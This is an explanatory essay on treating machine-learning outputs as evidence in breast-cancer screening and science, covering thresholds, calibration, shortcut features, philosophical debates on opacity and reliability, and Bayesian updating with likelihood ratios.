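# Machine-learning outputs as evidence: the expert in the loop in diagnosis and science

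## What does it mean to treat a model's output as evidence?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns to sort cases from examples that people have already sorted. Hospitals run classifiers on mammograms to find breast cancer and on chest X-rays to find collapsed lungs, and scientists use related models to decide which hypotheses to investigate further. Some of these models perform as well as specialists, but nobody can explain, in terms a person would understand, how a particular image led to a particular answer. One response is to treat the answer as evidence of limited weight. A qualified person checks it and considers it alongside everything else she knows before acting on it or believing it. The usual name for this is the expert in the loop.

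Breast screening shows the parts of the arrangement clearly because the numbers are large and many mistakes are discovered within a year or so.

### From a mammogram to a flag

A screening mammogram is a set of four X-ray views, two of each breast. A classifier that reads one woman's mammogram has already been trained on other women's. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (Wu, Phang and colleagues, 2019) describes that training. The team, at New York University, gathered 229,426 examinations from 141,473 patients and used biopsy reports to label each breast as cancer or no cancer. Only 5,832 examinations had a biopsy within 120 days, and those biopsies confirmed cancer in 985 breasts. The team labeled everything without a matching biopsy as free of findings, so for most of the examples "no cancer" meant that nobody had taken a sample. The positive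 labels had a different weakness. In about a third of the biopsied examinations, ultrasound or MRI had revealed a lesion that radiologists could not see on the mammogram, even when they looked again with the pathology report.

The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train it, a program measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that narrows the gap, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. No one tells the network to look for specks of calcium or ragged edges. Hunter and Holmes (2023), in *Where Medical Statistics Meets Artificial Intelligence*, contrast this with older statistical practice, in which an analyst picks the measurements by hand. A network extracts its own features, which often work better but are often hard to interpret.

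Commercial products start the same way. An early version of Transpara, a widely studied mammography system, was developed using about 180,000 normal and 9,000 abnormal mammograms, according to *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*. When the finished network processes a new mammogram, its weights stay fixed and it produces a score. In a recent version, scores run from 1 to 98, with higher scores indicating a more suspicious mammogram.

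Such a score ranks a woman's examination against others and does not give the percentage chance that she has cancer. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* describes how Transpara converts its raw score to a scale of ten steps, with roughly a tenth of all examinations on each. A woman who scores 10 is therefore among the most suspicious tenth. If fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, then more than nine in ten of those scoring 10 do not have it, even if all the cancers are in that group. A score is calibrated when it can be read as a probability, so that about 20% of cases scored at 20% have the disease. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women and found that its scores were not calibrated either.

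A model's score becomes a flag, which the radiologist sees as a suspected finding, only when it exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. People can choose that threshold with quite different aims. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a cut-off of 40 out of 100 because it matched the average radiologist's specificity, meaning that it left the same share of healthy women unflagged. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* reports that an older version of Transpara let the user set the level for marking an image, with 60 as the default. A flag is therefore partly a measurement and partly someone's decision about how many false alarms to accept.

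The step from image to score would remain opaque even if companies published every weight. Companies do keep some details secret, and *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* mentions a proprietary look-up table inside Transpara, but secrecy is not the main reason for the opacity. As Duede (2022) explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone can inspect and recompute all of it, yet its numbers have no interpretation in terms of breasts and tumours. Philosophers disagree about whether an expert needs such an interpretation.

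### Counting the errors

Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed seven months of screening at Johns Hopkins after the hospital adopted Transpara. The counts below include only women with no earlier breast surgery and no biopsy clip (a small marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample). A flag here means a score of 75 or more, which the manufacturer labels "elevated".

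| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 81 | 514 | 595 |
| No flag | 83 | 18,609 | 18,692 |
| Total | 164 | 19,123 | 19,287 |

The 514 healthy women with a flag are false positives, and the 83 women with cancer and no flag are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that received a flag, 81 of 164, or 49%. Specificity is the share of healthy women who did not receive a flag, about 97%. The base rate, the share of examined women who had cancer, was 8.5 per 1,000. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that turned out to be cancer, was 81 of 595, or 13.6%.

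That last figure surprises people who have just heard "97% specificity". Healthy women outnumbered women with cancer by more than a hundred to one, so a small error rate among the healthy produced far more flags than the cancers did. (Bayes' rule gives the general form of this calculation.)

Lowering the threshold to 43 makes "intermediate" scores count as flags as well. With the same scores for the same women, 151 of the 164 cancers are then flagged, and false positives rise from 514 to 6,812. About one flag in 46 is a cancer. An accuracy figure quoted without the threshold and the population leaves out much of what determines it.

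The table is also slightly less reliable than it looks. "No cancer" means no confirmed diagnosis within a year, and the radiologists could see the scores while they read. The tool may therefore have influenced who had a biopsy, and so which cancers were found in time to be counted.

### Verdict, evidence or hint

Suppose the woman's mammogram comes back with a score of 80. People can do three rather different things with that number.

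A clinic can treat a model's output as a verdict and call a woman back whenever her mammogram scores above the threshold. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, simulated this with 22,673 Swiss mammograms, assuming that every flagged woman went straight to further tests. They add that doing this in practice, with no radiologist involved, would be neither ethical nor legal. When the output is a verdict, the expert sets the threshold beforehand and audits the results afterwards, but does not judge individual cases.

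A bare verdict can also leave a doctor unable to choose a treatment. The course text *Decisions* (2025) gives an invented example. Treatment A shortens a patient's life by four years if he has the disease and has no effect on it if he doesn't. Treatment C does the reverse. Treatment B shortens his life by one year either way. On average, A is best when the probability of disease is below 25%, C is best when it is above 75%, and B is best in between. If a classifier returns only "yes", the doctor can't tell which side of 75% the patient is on, so she can't choose between B and C. Screening also has middle options, such as an ultrasound scan before a needle biopsy.

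A radiologist who treats the score of 80 as evidence weighs it as one consideration among several. Johns Hopkins used the output this way, as advice, and the radiologist made the final decision on recall. This approach requires the most from her. She needs her own opinion of the images and some idea of how likely a flag is to mean cancer in a patient like this one. That likelihood varies. Among women with a biopsy clip, only 4.9% of elevated scores were cancers, compared with 13.6% in the table above. She then has to adjust her opinion by about the right amount, which is difficult.

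The remaining possibility is to use the output as a hint about where to look, and to drop it after looking. In *MammoSeek* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a detector proposes suspicious spots and a language model picks which ones to enlarge. Most of the proposals are false positives, and the designers accept this because the list only directs attention.

Duede makes the same point about science with an example from knot theory. Researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot from a set of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%, so there was probably some connection. They then measured how much each input mattered to the prediction and built a conjecture around the three that mattered most. A proof of such a conjecture doesn't depend on the network. Duede thinks opacity becomes a problem mainly when someone presents an output as a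 finding in its own right or bases a high-stakes decision on it. An expert who treats an output as a hint needs an independent way to settle the question and enough time to use it. Mathematicians can use proof, but a radiologist with a full worklist may only be able to look at the same image again.

In the clinic, the same software can provide a hint, evidence and a verdict. A circle on the image draws the radiologist's eye to a shadow (hint), the shadow turns out to be ambiguous, and the high score makes her more inclined to recall the patient (evidence). If she recalls every marked case because questioning the marks takes too long, she is treating the score as a verdict, even if the hospital's protocol calls it something else. Regulators make related but different distinctions. The international scheme in the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* grades software partly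 by whether its output serves to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or merely to inform it.

### The expert's two jobs

An expert in the loop checks the model's output and adds information that the model never had, and these two jobs are easy to confuse.

Checking a flag means looking at the marked spot and judging whether the mark is justified. Ambinder and colleagues show images in which Transpara marked a gel-based biopsy clip, a metal clip and an old surgical scar. A radiologist who recognises a clip can discount the mark at once. But at the lower threshold the software flagged 151 of the 164 cancers and placed a mark on the cancer itself in only 142. In the other nine, a radiologist could correctly dismiss the mark and still miss a cancer elsewhere in the breast. Checking flags also doesn't help with cancers that were never flagged. The radiologists found 73 cancers in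 women whose scores were below the elevated range, including seven with scores in the lowest category.

The other job depends on what the expert knows that the software doesn't. The version of Transpara in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, used only the image, without the woman's age, risk factors or earlier mammograms. The Swedish radiologists whose original readings went into the *Reader bias* study had the woman's biopsy history and any symptom she had reported. Older images provided part of the reassurance about the surgical scar at Johns Hopkins by showing that it hadn't changed. A colleague who saw only the image the software had processed could do the checking, up to a point, but could not have supplied this additional information.

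American law mainly describes how a professional should be able to check a model's output. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, explains that some decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it is meant to let a professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it. The FDA last reissued its guidance on the subject, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 29, 2026. It is not obvious what the basis for an opaque score would be, since the radiologist can review the tissue under the mark but not how the model arrived at the score of 80.

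### How a learned model differs from a laboratory test

Medicine has always relied on fallible signals, which raises the question of what is new about a model's output. One such signal is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate produces. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Prostate-Specific Antigen (PSA) Test*, no single level separates normal from abnormal, and only about 25% of men who have a biopsy because of a raised result turn out to have prostate cancer. That predictive value is not dramatically higher than the mammogram flag's. Doctors already treat a raised PSA as evidence: they may repeat the test after six to eight weeks, examine the patient, or order a scan.

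A PSA test and an image classifier differ in what doctors know about their errors. PSA is one identified substance, and the institute can name causes of a raised level other than cancer (an enlarged prostate, infection, a recent biopsy, hard cycling), as well as drugs that lower it. A doctor can ask about each. Repeating the PSA test also provides a new measurement, while rerunning a fixed classifier on the same image does not.

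Nobody chooses the features a learned model uses, and some of them are bad. The standard example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by putting a drain in the chest, so drains and collapsed lungs tend to appear together in a hospital's archive, and a network can lower its training error by detecting drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier classifier that scored 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. In their own model the gap was much smaller, 0.84 against 0.81, so the size of the problem varies. Worse performance on images without drains is worrying because the patients who most need to be flagged are those who haven't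 been treated yet, and they have no drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports a similar problem in another classifier's scores, which were too confident when a drain was present and not confident enough when it was absent.

Models can also fail when the data change but the disease doesn't. Blum and colleagues applied one threshold to images from three makes of mammography machine. The model flagged 23.5% of the images from a Siemens device and 5.0% of those from a Philips device, where it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found. Kelly and colleagues set their thresholds on images from around 2016, then ran the system silently at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and the team had to reset the thresholds after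 about two weeks. The New York classifier from 2019 had the opposite problem when Ding and colleagues tested it on an outside dataset. It ranked examinations as well as before, but its scores had shifted, and a threshold that caught 45% of cancerous breasts in the New York data caught 24% of suspicious ones in the outside dataset.

This difference is one of degree. Hospitals can learn what skews a model's output, much as they learned how cycling affects PSA levels, and the finding about biopsy clips is one example. But Ambinder and colleagues could not say which features of the images caused the extra false alarms, and a new software version or a new machine may make such findings outdated.

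### What the arrangement has to settle

Calling an output evidence leaves most of the practical questions open. Can a radiologist responsibly rely on a score whose reasons she can't inspect, if its track record is good? If she has seen nothing suspicious and the software flags the image, how much should she change her judgment? Someone also has to deal with the 514 false alarms, and it matters whether her review removes them before they reach the patient. If she and the model agree, their agreement may or may not count as two independent pieces of evidence, since both judgments are based on the same image.

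Other questions are about how people behave. Do experts who use a model do better than experts who don't? If they give its advice too much or too little weight, can training or design correct that? Scientists also need to know what counts as confirmation when a model proposes something no one has observed. And an expert's review may sometimes make the result worse. If she no longer reviews the output in those cases, who is responsible for the errors?

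## Must an expert understand how the model works?

Nobody can state the reasoning behind the scores that some machine-learning models give mammograms. Some philosophers think this leaves a radiologist without good grounds for relying on such a score. Others think a good enough track record would give her those grounds, and some would have the hospital choose a model she can follow instead.

### The argument from opacity

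The usual definition of epistemic opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. As Duede reports it, a process is epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know everything that bears on whether the process entitles her to a claim. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and the grounds for it.) Kathleen Creel, another philosopher of science, separates three things a person might not know: the general rule that turns mammograms into scores, how the program's code and weights carry out that rule, and what happened when the program processed a particular image. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls these gaps functional, structural and run opacity.

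Nobody can state the general rule that a deep network (one with many layers) follows, because the rule came from training and was not written by a person. People can still learn something about single cases. Once doctors at Johns Hopkins knew that biopsy clips caused false alarms, they could explain some individual marks, though they understood the general rule no better than before.

It takes only a short argument to get from opacity to distrust:

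1. A person should accept a claim on the strength of some process only if someone can assess everything that bears on whether the process supports the claim.
2. Nobody can assess all of that for a deep network.
3. So nobody should accept a claim merely because a deep network's output supports it.

Creel wants transparency partly because it helps people detect artifacts, the accidental features of data that a model may have learned to exploit. As an example, Grote cites a study in which Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. They found that many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A doctor who had known this would have rejected those models. But DeGrave and his colleagues found the fault even though the models were opaque to them too. Their result is a good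 reason to investigate how a model fails, which is a weaker demand than a complete assessment of how it works.

Duede accepts the conclusion when someone presents an output as a finding. A network's accuracy on data not used in training gives some reason to expect further accuracy, but he thinks such support usually falls short of what a scientific discipline requires. He argues, however, that people can also use an output without accepting any claim because of it. He draws on Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper's distinction between the context of discovery, which covers how someone came by an idea, and the context of justification, which covers the reasons for believing it. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream has to support it with an experiment, but she doesn't have to defend the dream. If a network's output only leads people to a hypothesis that they then establish by other means, the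 network's opacity does not weaken the result.

### A theorem about knots

The knot example from earlier is Duede's clearest case, and its details matter for judging it. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that are the same for all equivalent knots. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others, such as the volume, come from geometry. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021) reports work by mathematicians and DeepMind researchers who suspected that the algebraic and geometric invariants were connected.

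According to Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the researchers chose about a dozen geometric invariants, computed them for 2.7 million knots, and trained the network to predict the signature from them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the network's wrong predictions were never off by more than 2. Its error was most sensitive to three inputs: the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, which is a complex number, and the longitudinal translation λ.

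The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. When they plotted it against the signature, the signature came out at roughly half the slope. That suggested a first conjecture, in which σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

They suspected that one category of knots might break this, generated about 36,000 of them, and found counterexamples. The version they finally proved is

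|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

where inj is the injectivity radius, another geometric invariant. It can be very small, and when it is, the right-hand side becomes large and the formula allows a wider gap between the signature and half the slope. This leaves room for the knots that broke the first version.

The proof would be just as good if the network had been right 60% of the time instead of 78%, or right for silly reasons. *KAN* (2024) later reported better accuracy on the same problem with a different and much smaller kind of network. The original team had found that the signature depended mostly on the imaginary part of μ, whereas the newer results pointed mostly to the real part. Mathematicians can accept the theorem without settling that disagreement, because the proof doesn't depend on how either network works.

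Duede argues that the team did not interpret the network when they worked out which inputs mattered, because the inputs were never hidden. The researchers could have tried combinations of inputs until they found the most predictive ones, and measuring sensitivity was just faster.

Davis accepts the mathematics but thinks the network's part in it was small. It identified three useful numbers out of twelve, and people did the rest. The slope alone predicts the signature with the same 78% accuracy, so a single formula captured everything a network with about 200,000 adjustable values had learned. He argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. This doesn't affect Duede's point about proof, but it makes the example weaker evidence that scientists gain something by tolerating opacity, because they could probably have found the theorem without an opaque model.

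The same project contains a better example, which Duede doesn't use, involving symmetric groups, which describe the ways of rearranging a set. From two elements of such a group, mathematicians can construct a graph, sometimes with hundreds of thousands of nodes, and a short polynomial. An old conjecture holds that the graph determines the polynomial. The team trained a network on 24,000 examples, analysed it, and unexpectedly found that certain edges of the graph were especially important. They used this to formulate and prove a result that Davis calls a major step toward the conjecture. He says his complaint about the knots does not apply here, since the graphs are enormous and the relation is complicated. The opaque model probably helped people find something they would have struggled to find otherwise, and the proof does not depend on it.

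### Where aftershocks fall

Duede's other case does not end in a proof. Large earthquakes set off smaller ones nearby, and seismologists want to forecast where. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) divided the ground around each of 118 large earthquakes into cubes five kilometres on a side and labeled each cube by whether it had an aftershock within a year. They used the estimated slip of the fault to calculate how the earthquake had changed the stress in each cube, then trained a network to predict the label from those changes.

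They measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC, as in the collapsed-lung studies earlier. The curve plots, at every possible threshold, the share of aftershock cubes that the model flags against the share of quiet cubes that it flags by mistake. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The network's AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the most widely used physical criterion, Coulomb failure stress change, which estimates how far an earthquake has pushed other faults toward slipping. Even so, at a threshold of 0.5, only 6% of the cubes the network flagged had an aftershock, compared with 3% for the Coulomb criterion at its own threshold.

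Duede takes the gap in AUC as a hint that the theory could be much better. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the forecasts for an idealised fault. According to Duede, geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant, and the improved theory now rests on its own physics and predictions, regardless of how the network produced its forecasts.

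That account gives the network too much credit. DeVries and colleagues themselves wrote that earlier studies had used several such quantities successfully. As far as they knew, only one of the three, the sum of the absolute values of the stress components, was new. In their results, two of the measures scored about 0.847 without any network.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, pressed the point further. They replaced the network and its 13,451 adjustable values with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. With one measure of stress as its input and two adjustable values, it also reached an AUC of 0.85. The team behind the network had in fact reported about the same figure for the same stress measures in 2017. Mignan and Broccardo then dropped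 stress altogether and used only the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d of the fault, both in metres. The AUC rose slightly, to 0.86. The entire model is

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

Anyone can see what this model does. For a fault that slipped one metre, its output is about 0.71 for a cube 10 kilometres away and about 0.20 for a cube 100 kilometres away. These outputs are not calibrated probabilities, since only 5.4% of the cubes flagged at a threshold of 0.5 had aftershocks. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks become rarer with distance. The Coulomb criterion was also a weak baseline, since earlier work had found that physical models built on it did worse than purely statistical ones. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suspects that the criterion would have scored about 0.85 under a different assumption about how much of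 the regional stress an earthquake relieves, although he calls this speculation.

Duede's logical claim still holds, because where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true, and this applies to bad hints as well as good ones. But the example doesn't show a historical discovery that needed the network, and there may have been no discovery at all. The knot example is different because DeepMind (2021) described the link between signature and geometry as one that existing theory had not suggested, so a simpler method would still have led to something new.

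The aftershock case also shows a drawback of opacity that Duede's argument leaves out. People have to decide which hints to follow, and an opaque model makes it hard to tell whether a high score reflects an unknown mechanism or a familiar one. A seismologist would have recognized a forecast based on distance immediately. With the network, it took a separate team and a second analysis to show that distance was enough for the forecast. Opacity made an unremarkable result look like a clue to an unknown mechanism, though it didn't make any conclusion less justified in this case.

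### Can a track record be enough?

Duede argues that opacity can be acceptable when some other justification is available. The reliabilists go further and reject the first premise of the argument from opacity. They claim that people can be entitled to believe an output because the process behind it is usually right, whether or not anyone can explain it.

The best-known medical argument that an expert need not understand how a model works comes from the philosopher Alex John London. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his case before arguing against it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on such drugs because the drugs have proved effective. London thinks patients care more about whether something works than about whether their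 doctor can explain it. A less accurate model misses more disease, so he argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy. On Grote's reading, London wants medical models to be tested in the same way as other treatments, ideally in randomised trials.

I find the comparison with drugs persuasive up to a point, a reader might say, and Grote identifies where it stops.

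Unlike aspirin, which is the same chemical in every hospital, a classifier receives input that varies with the equipment and the room. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left it with many images it could not grade. The Swiss mammograms from different makes of machine are a similar case. A trial therefore supports a model only under the conditions of the trial. This is more a reason to keep track records local and recent than an objection to relying on them, and London himself asks for empirical testing and regulation.

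Grote also worries that good overall performance may not show whether a model is reliable for a particular patient. The Johns Hopkins figures support this concern, because a doctor who knew only how often elevated scores were right in women without a biopsy clip would trust them too much in women with one.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma try to say what a track record should include. They call their view computational reliabilism and give four grounds for believing an opaque system's output: tests that it does what it should, checks that it holds up when conditions vary, a history of successes and failures in use, and expert knowledge. Grote thinks these are the right topics but too vague to apply, since nobody has said how much robustness is enough for a medical model. He also points out that their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than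 an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a poor predecessor would qualify.

Rathkopf's *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2026) reports a harder objection from the philosopher Ramón Alvarado. To rely on a model in rigorous work, Alvarado argues, people need to know how and why it fails, and they generally can't trace a deep network's error to the step that caused it. Rathkopf replies that people instead need to know the circumstances in which errors occur, and enough about the subject to filter the outputs or treat some of them with caution. The requirement of reliability applies to the whole workflow, including the checks that people build around the model.

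His main example is AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It sometimes predicts a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Its designers couldn't eliminate the error, but biochemists know that such stretches tend to be loose and exposed, so the software favours candidate structures with that property. It also attaches a confidence score to each part of the result, and the designers tested those scores on proteins outside the training data. In a simpler case, a radiologist who discounts a mark on a biopsy clip is also using knowledge of the subject to handle a model's error.

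Rathkopf also disagrees directly with Duede. He argues that discovery and justification are not as separate as Popper made them. Scientists choose which suggestions to pursue partly by how reliable they expect the source to be, and AlphaFold's developers had to give theoretical reasons for expecting good predictions before anyone had tested them on a large scale. Duede could accept most of this, since he says that a model's accuracy gives people a reason to pursue one line of inquiry over another. They disagree mainly about outputs that people use as findings. Duede cites an earlier version of AlphaFold as a case where opacity blocks the evaluation that a finding needs, while Rathkopf thinks a well-tested workflow can provide enough evaluation.

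Rathkopf's view is more convincing when people must act before confirmation arrives. A weather forecast is useful only before the weather that would confirm it, so an opaque forecast would be useless if forecasters had to treat it as a mere suggestion until then. A record of accurate forecasts under similar conditions is a sensible reason to act on a new one.

### Models that people can follow

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin questions why anyone uses opaque models at all. She calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained it so that a person with the right background can understand how the inputs lead to the output. Examples include a short decision tree and the aftershock formula, which uses distance and slip. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin rejects many researchers' assumption that such models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful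 features, such as age or blood pressure. Analysts who can see what a model is doing can also correct their data and build a better one. Rudin would allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only after someone has shown that no interpretable model does as well.

The earthquake study fits her argument closely. Each cube was described by twelve numbers, and a model with two adjustable values performed as well as one with thousands. Mignan concludes much the same, that simple methods are often enough for tables of numbers and that deep learning is better suited to images and waveforms.

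Mammograms are a harder test because they are images. Rudin and her co-author Joanna Radin cite studies in which researchers added interpretable constraints to image-recognition networks without losing much accuracy. Grote takes a middle position, doubting that very simple models are feasible for such tasks but seeing promise in deep networks with interpretable parts, such as a mammography system that Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues designed around the way radiologists reason from earlier cases.

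The common alternative is to keep the opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. A saliency map, for instance, colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the output. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds by comparing maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one whose weights were random. Often the maps hardly changed, so they could not have been revealing much about what the network had learned. Even a faithful map, Grote notes, shows a doctor where to look without telling her what to see there. (How such displays affect doctors' decisions is a separate matter.)

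Hatherley and colleagues give another argument for interpretability, which doesn't depend on Rudin being right about accuracy. A model helps patients only if doctors use it well, and doctors may ignore a model they can't understand. A somewhat less accurate model that doctors use properly could then do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread. This is possible, but doctors can misread interpretable models too, and this claim about how doctors behave needs evidence from practice as much as London's claim does.

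One example from Hatherley and colleagues seems to count against their view. They quote a pathologist who wanted software only to pick out suspicious areas: "You can just look at it and it doesn't have to be very accurate." They infer that for such users, understanding the software's reasons may matter more than its accuracy. But Duede's point about hints applies here too, because someone who is going to examine the tissue anyway has little need of the reasons.

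If an interpretable model performs as well as an opaque one on the same patients, there is little reason to use the opaque one, because the interpretable model's faults are easier to find. The choice is worth debating only when accuracy differs, and then the size of the difference matters more than any general principle about interpretability.

### Diagnosis with and without a biopsy

Duede lists diagnosis among the high-stakes settings where a person's inability to explain an output can raise reasonable doubt about the decision, and he doesn't claim that his argument covers it. Still, part of breast screening has the structure he describes. The software flags a mammogram, the radiologist recalls the woman, and a doctor takes a tissue sample. The pathologist who finds cancer in the sample doesn't need the software's score, so the diagnosis is as secure as if the radiologist had noticed the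 lump herself.

The biopsy justifies the diagnosis, but somebody first had to decide to do it. If the score of 80 tipped the radiologist toward recalling the woman, it was part of her justification for an action with its own risks, and a later biopsy can't supply that justification in advance. The radiologist has used the output as evidence. Duede's division into findings and hints has no obvious place for this use, because she neither accepts the output as a finding nor drops it after looking. She needs some reason to think that scores like this one go with cancer in women like this one, and a track record provides that kind of reason.

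When a mammogram scores too low to be flagged, no independent test follows, because doctors don't biopsy a breast that looks normal. If a radiologist spends less time on low-scoring mammograms, she is depending on the model's reliability, and a mistake may come to light only when a cancer appears later.

Grote observes that many diseases have no known biomarker (a measurable sign of the disease in the body), so doctors can't always check a diagnosis with something like a biopsy. Predictions can also be hard to check. Grote describes a model by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues that uses health records to warn of acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. A doctor could test the warning by waiting, but its purpose is to let her act. If she changes the treatment and the kidneys stay healthy, she can't tell whether she prevented an injury or responded to a false alarm. She also can't easily check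 the prediction herself. Grote counts predicting kidney failure among the tasks where models far outperform clinicians, because so many variables are involved.

Tomašev's team sought other kinds of assurance by testing whether the model could also predict known biomarkers of kidney injury and by removing individual variables to see how the output changed. Such checks can expose a model that depends on something absurd, but they don't amount to understanding it, and Grote doubts that they guarantee stable performance. A doctor who receives one of the model's warnings has to judge it by how often similar warnings have been right in similar patients and by whatever she knows about when the model goes wrong.

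A reliable workflow may be hard to build for poorly understood diseases. Rathkopf concedes that people can build one only where they already know a good deal about the subject, since they need that knowledge to recognize which outputs to distrust. Doctors often lack such knowledge about a disease without a biomarker. They may also disagree about which past patients had it, which makes the model's track record uncertain. An interpretable model would at least let them see which variables it relies on, though they might not know whether those variables have anything to do with the disease.

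## How much should one flag change an expert's mind?

How far a flag should move an expert depends on how likely the condition was beforehand and on how much more often the model flags people who have it than people who don't. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two, and it is simplest with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, meaning one person with the condition for every nine without it. The rule is then a single multiplication:

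odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

A flag's likelihood ratio is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, divided by the share of people without it whom the model flags. If the ratio were 1, flags would be equally common in both groups, and the expert would learn nothing from a flag.

### The same flag in two clinics

In a hypothetical programme, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. It flags 48 of the women with cancer and 497 of the 9,940 without it, so about 9% of its flags are right. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 80% divided by 5%, or 16, so a flag raises the odds of cancer from about 1:166 to about 1:10.

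Suppose a clinic uses the same model for women with symptoms, one in ten of whom has cancer. The odds start at 1 to 9, and the flag multiplies them by 16 to give 16 to 9, or about a 64% chance of cancer. The flag is equally strong evidence in both places, but the women in the clinic were much more likely to have cancer to begin with.

The absence of a flag works the same way, with a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 95%, or about 0.21. It lowers a woman's chance of cancer to about 0.13% in the screening programme and about 2.3% in the clinic. The clinic figure is still nearly four times the average woman's chance in the screening programme before examination.

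A radiologist can start from the base rate and raise or lower the odds for a woman's age, symptoms or earlier images. But if the radiologist has already read the flagged mammogram, her opinion and the flag rest partly on the same information, and multiplying her odds by 16 would count some of it twice.

A flag also carries less information than the score behind it. In the Johns Hopkins counts given earlier, a score of 75 or more had a likelihood ratio of about 18. Lowering the threshold to 43 reduces the ratio for a flag to about 2.6, but that averages over very different scores. For scores between 43 and 74, the ratio is only about 1.3, so such a score should raise a radiologist's estimate only from 0.85% to about 1.1%. If the software shows her a mark without the score, she can't tell whether the evidence is strong or almost worthless.

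### Turning a score into a probability

Many classifiers return a number between 0 and 1 that can be far from the actual probability, though people naturally read it as one. In *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2023) trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to pick out molecules that are chemically active against a particular protein. Its output is the share of trees that voted "active". When 30% of the trees did so, the probability that the molecule was active was about 40%. At 50% it was about 75%, and at 100% it was 92%. The output measures agreement among trees, which need not equal the frequency of active molecules among those with the same output.

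*Decisions* applies this curve to the invented patient with three possible treatments. A doctor who read a score of 0.6 as a 60% probability would choose the intermediate treatment B. But the real probability would be above 75%, where the intensive treatment C is better. The mistake could shorten such patients' lives by up to about seven months on average.

People check calibration by comparing predictions with what happened. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, demonstrate the checks on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used its predictions for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The crudest check compares totals, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of the predicted probabilities. Another check measures whether the predictions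 are too extreme or not extreme enough, and ADNEX did well on it.

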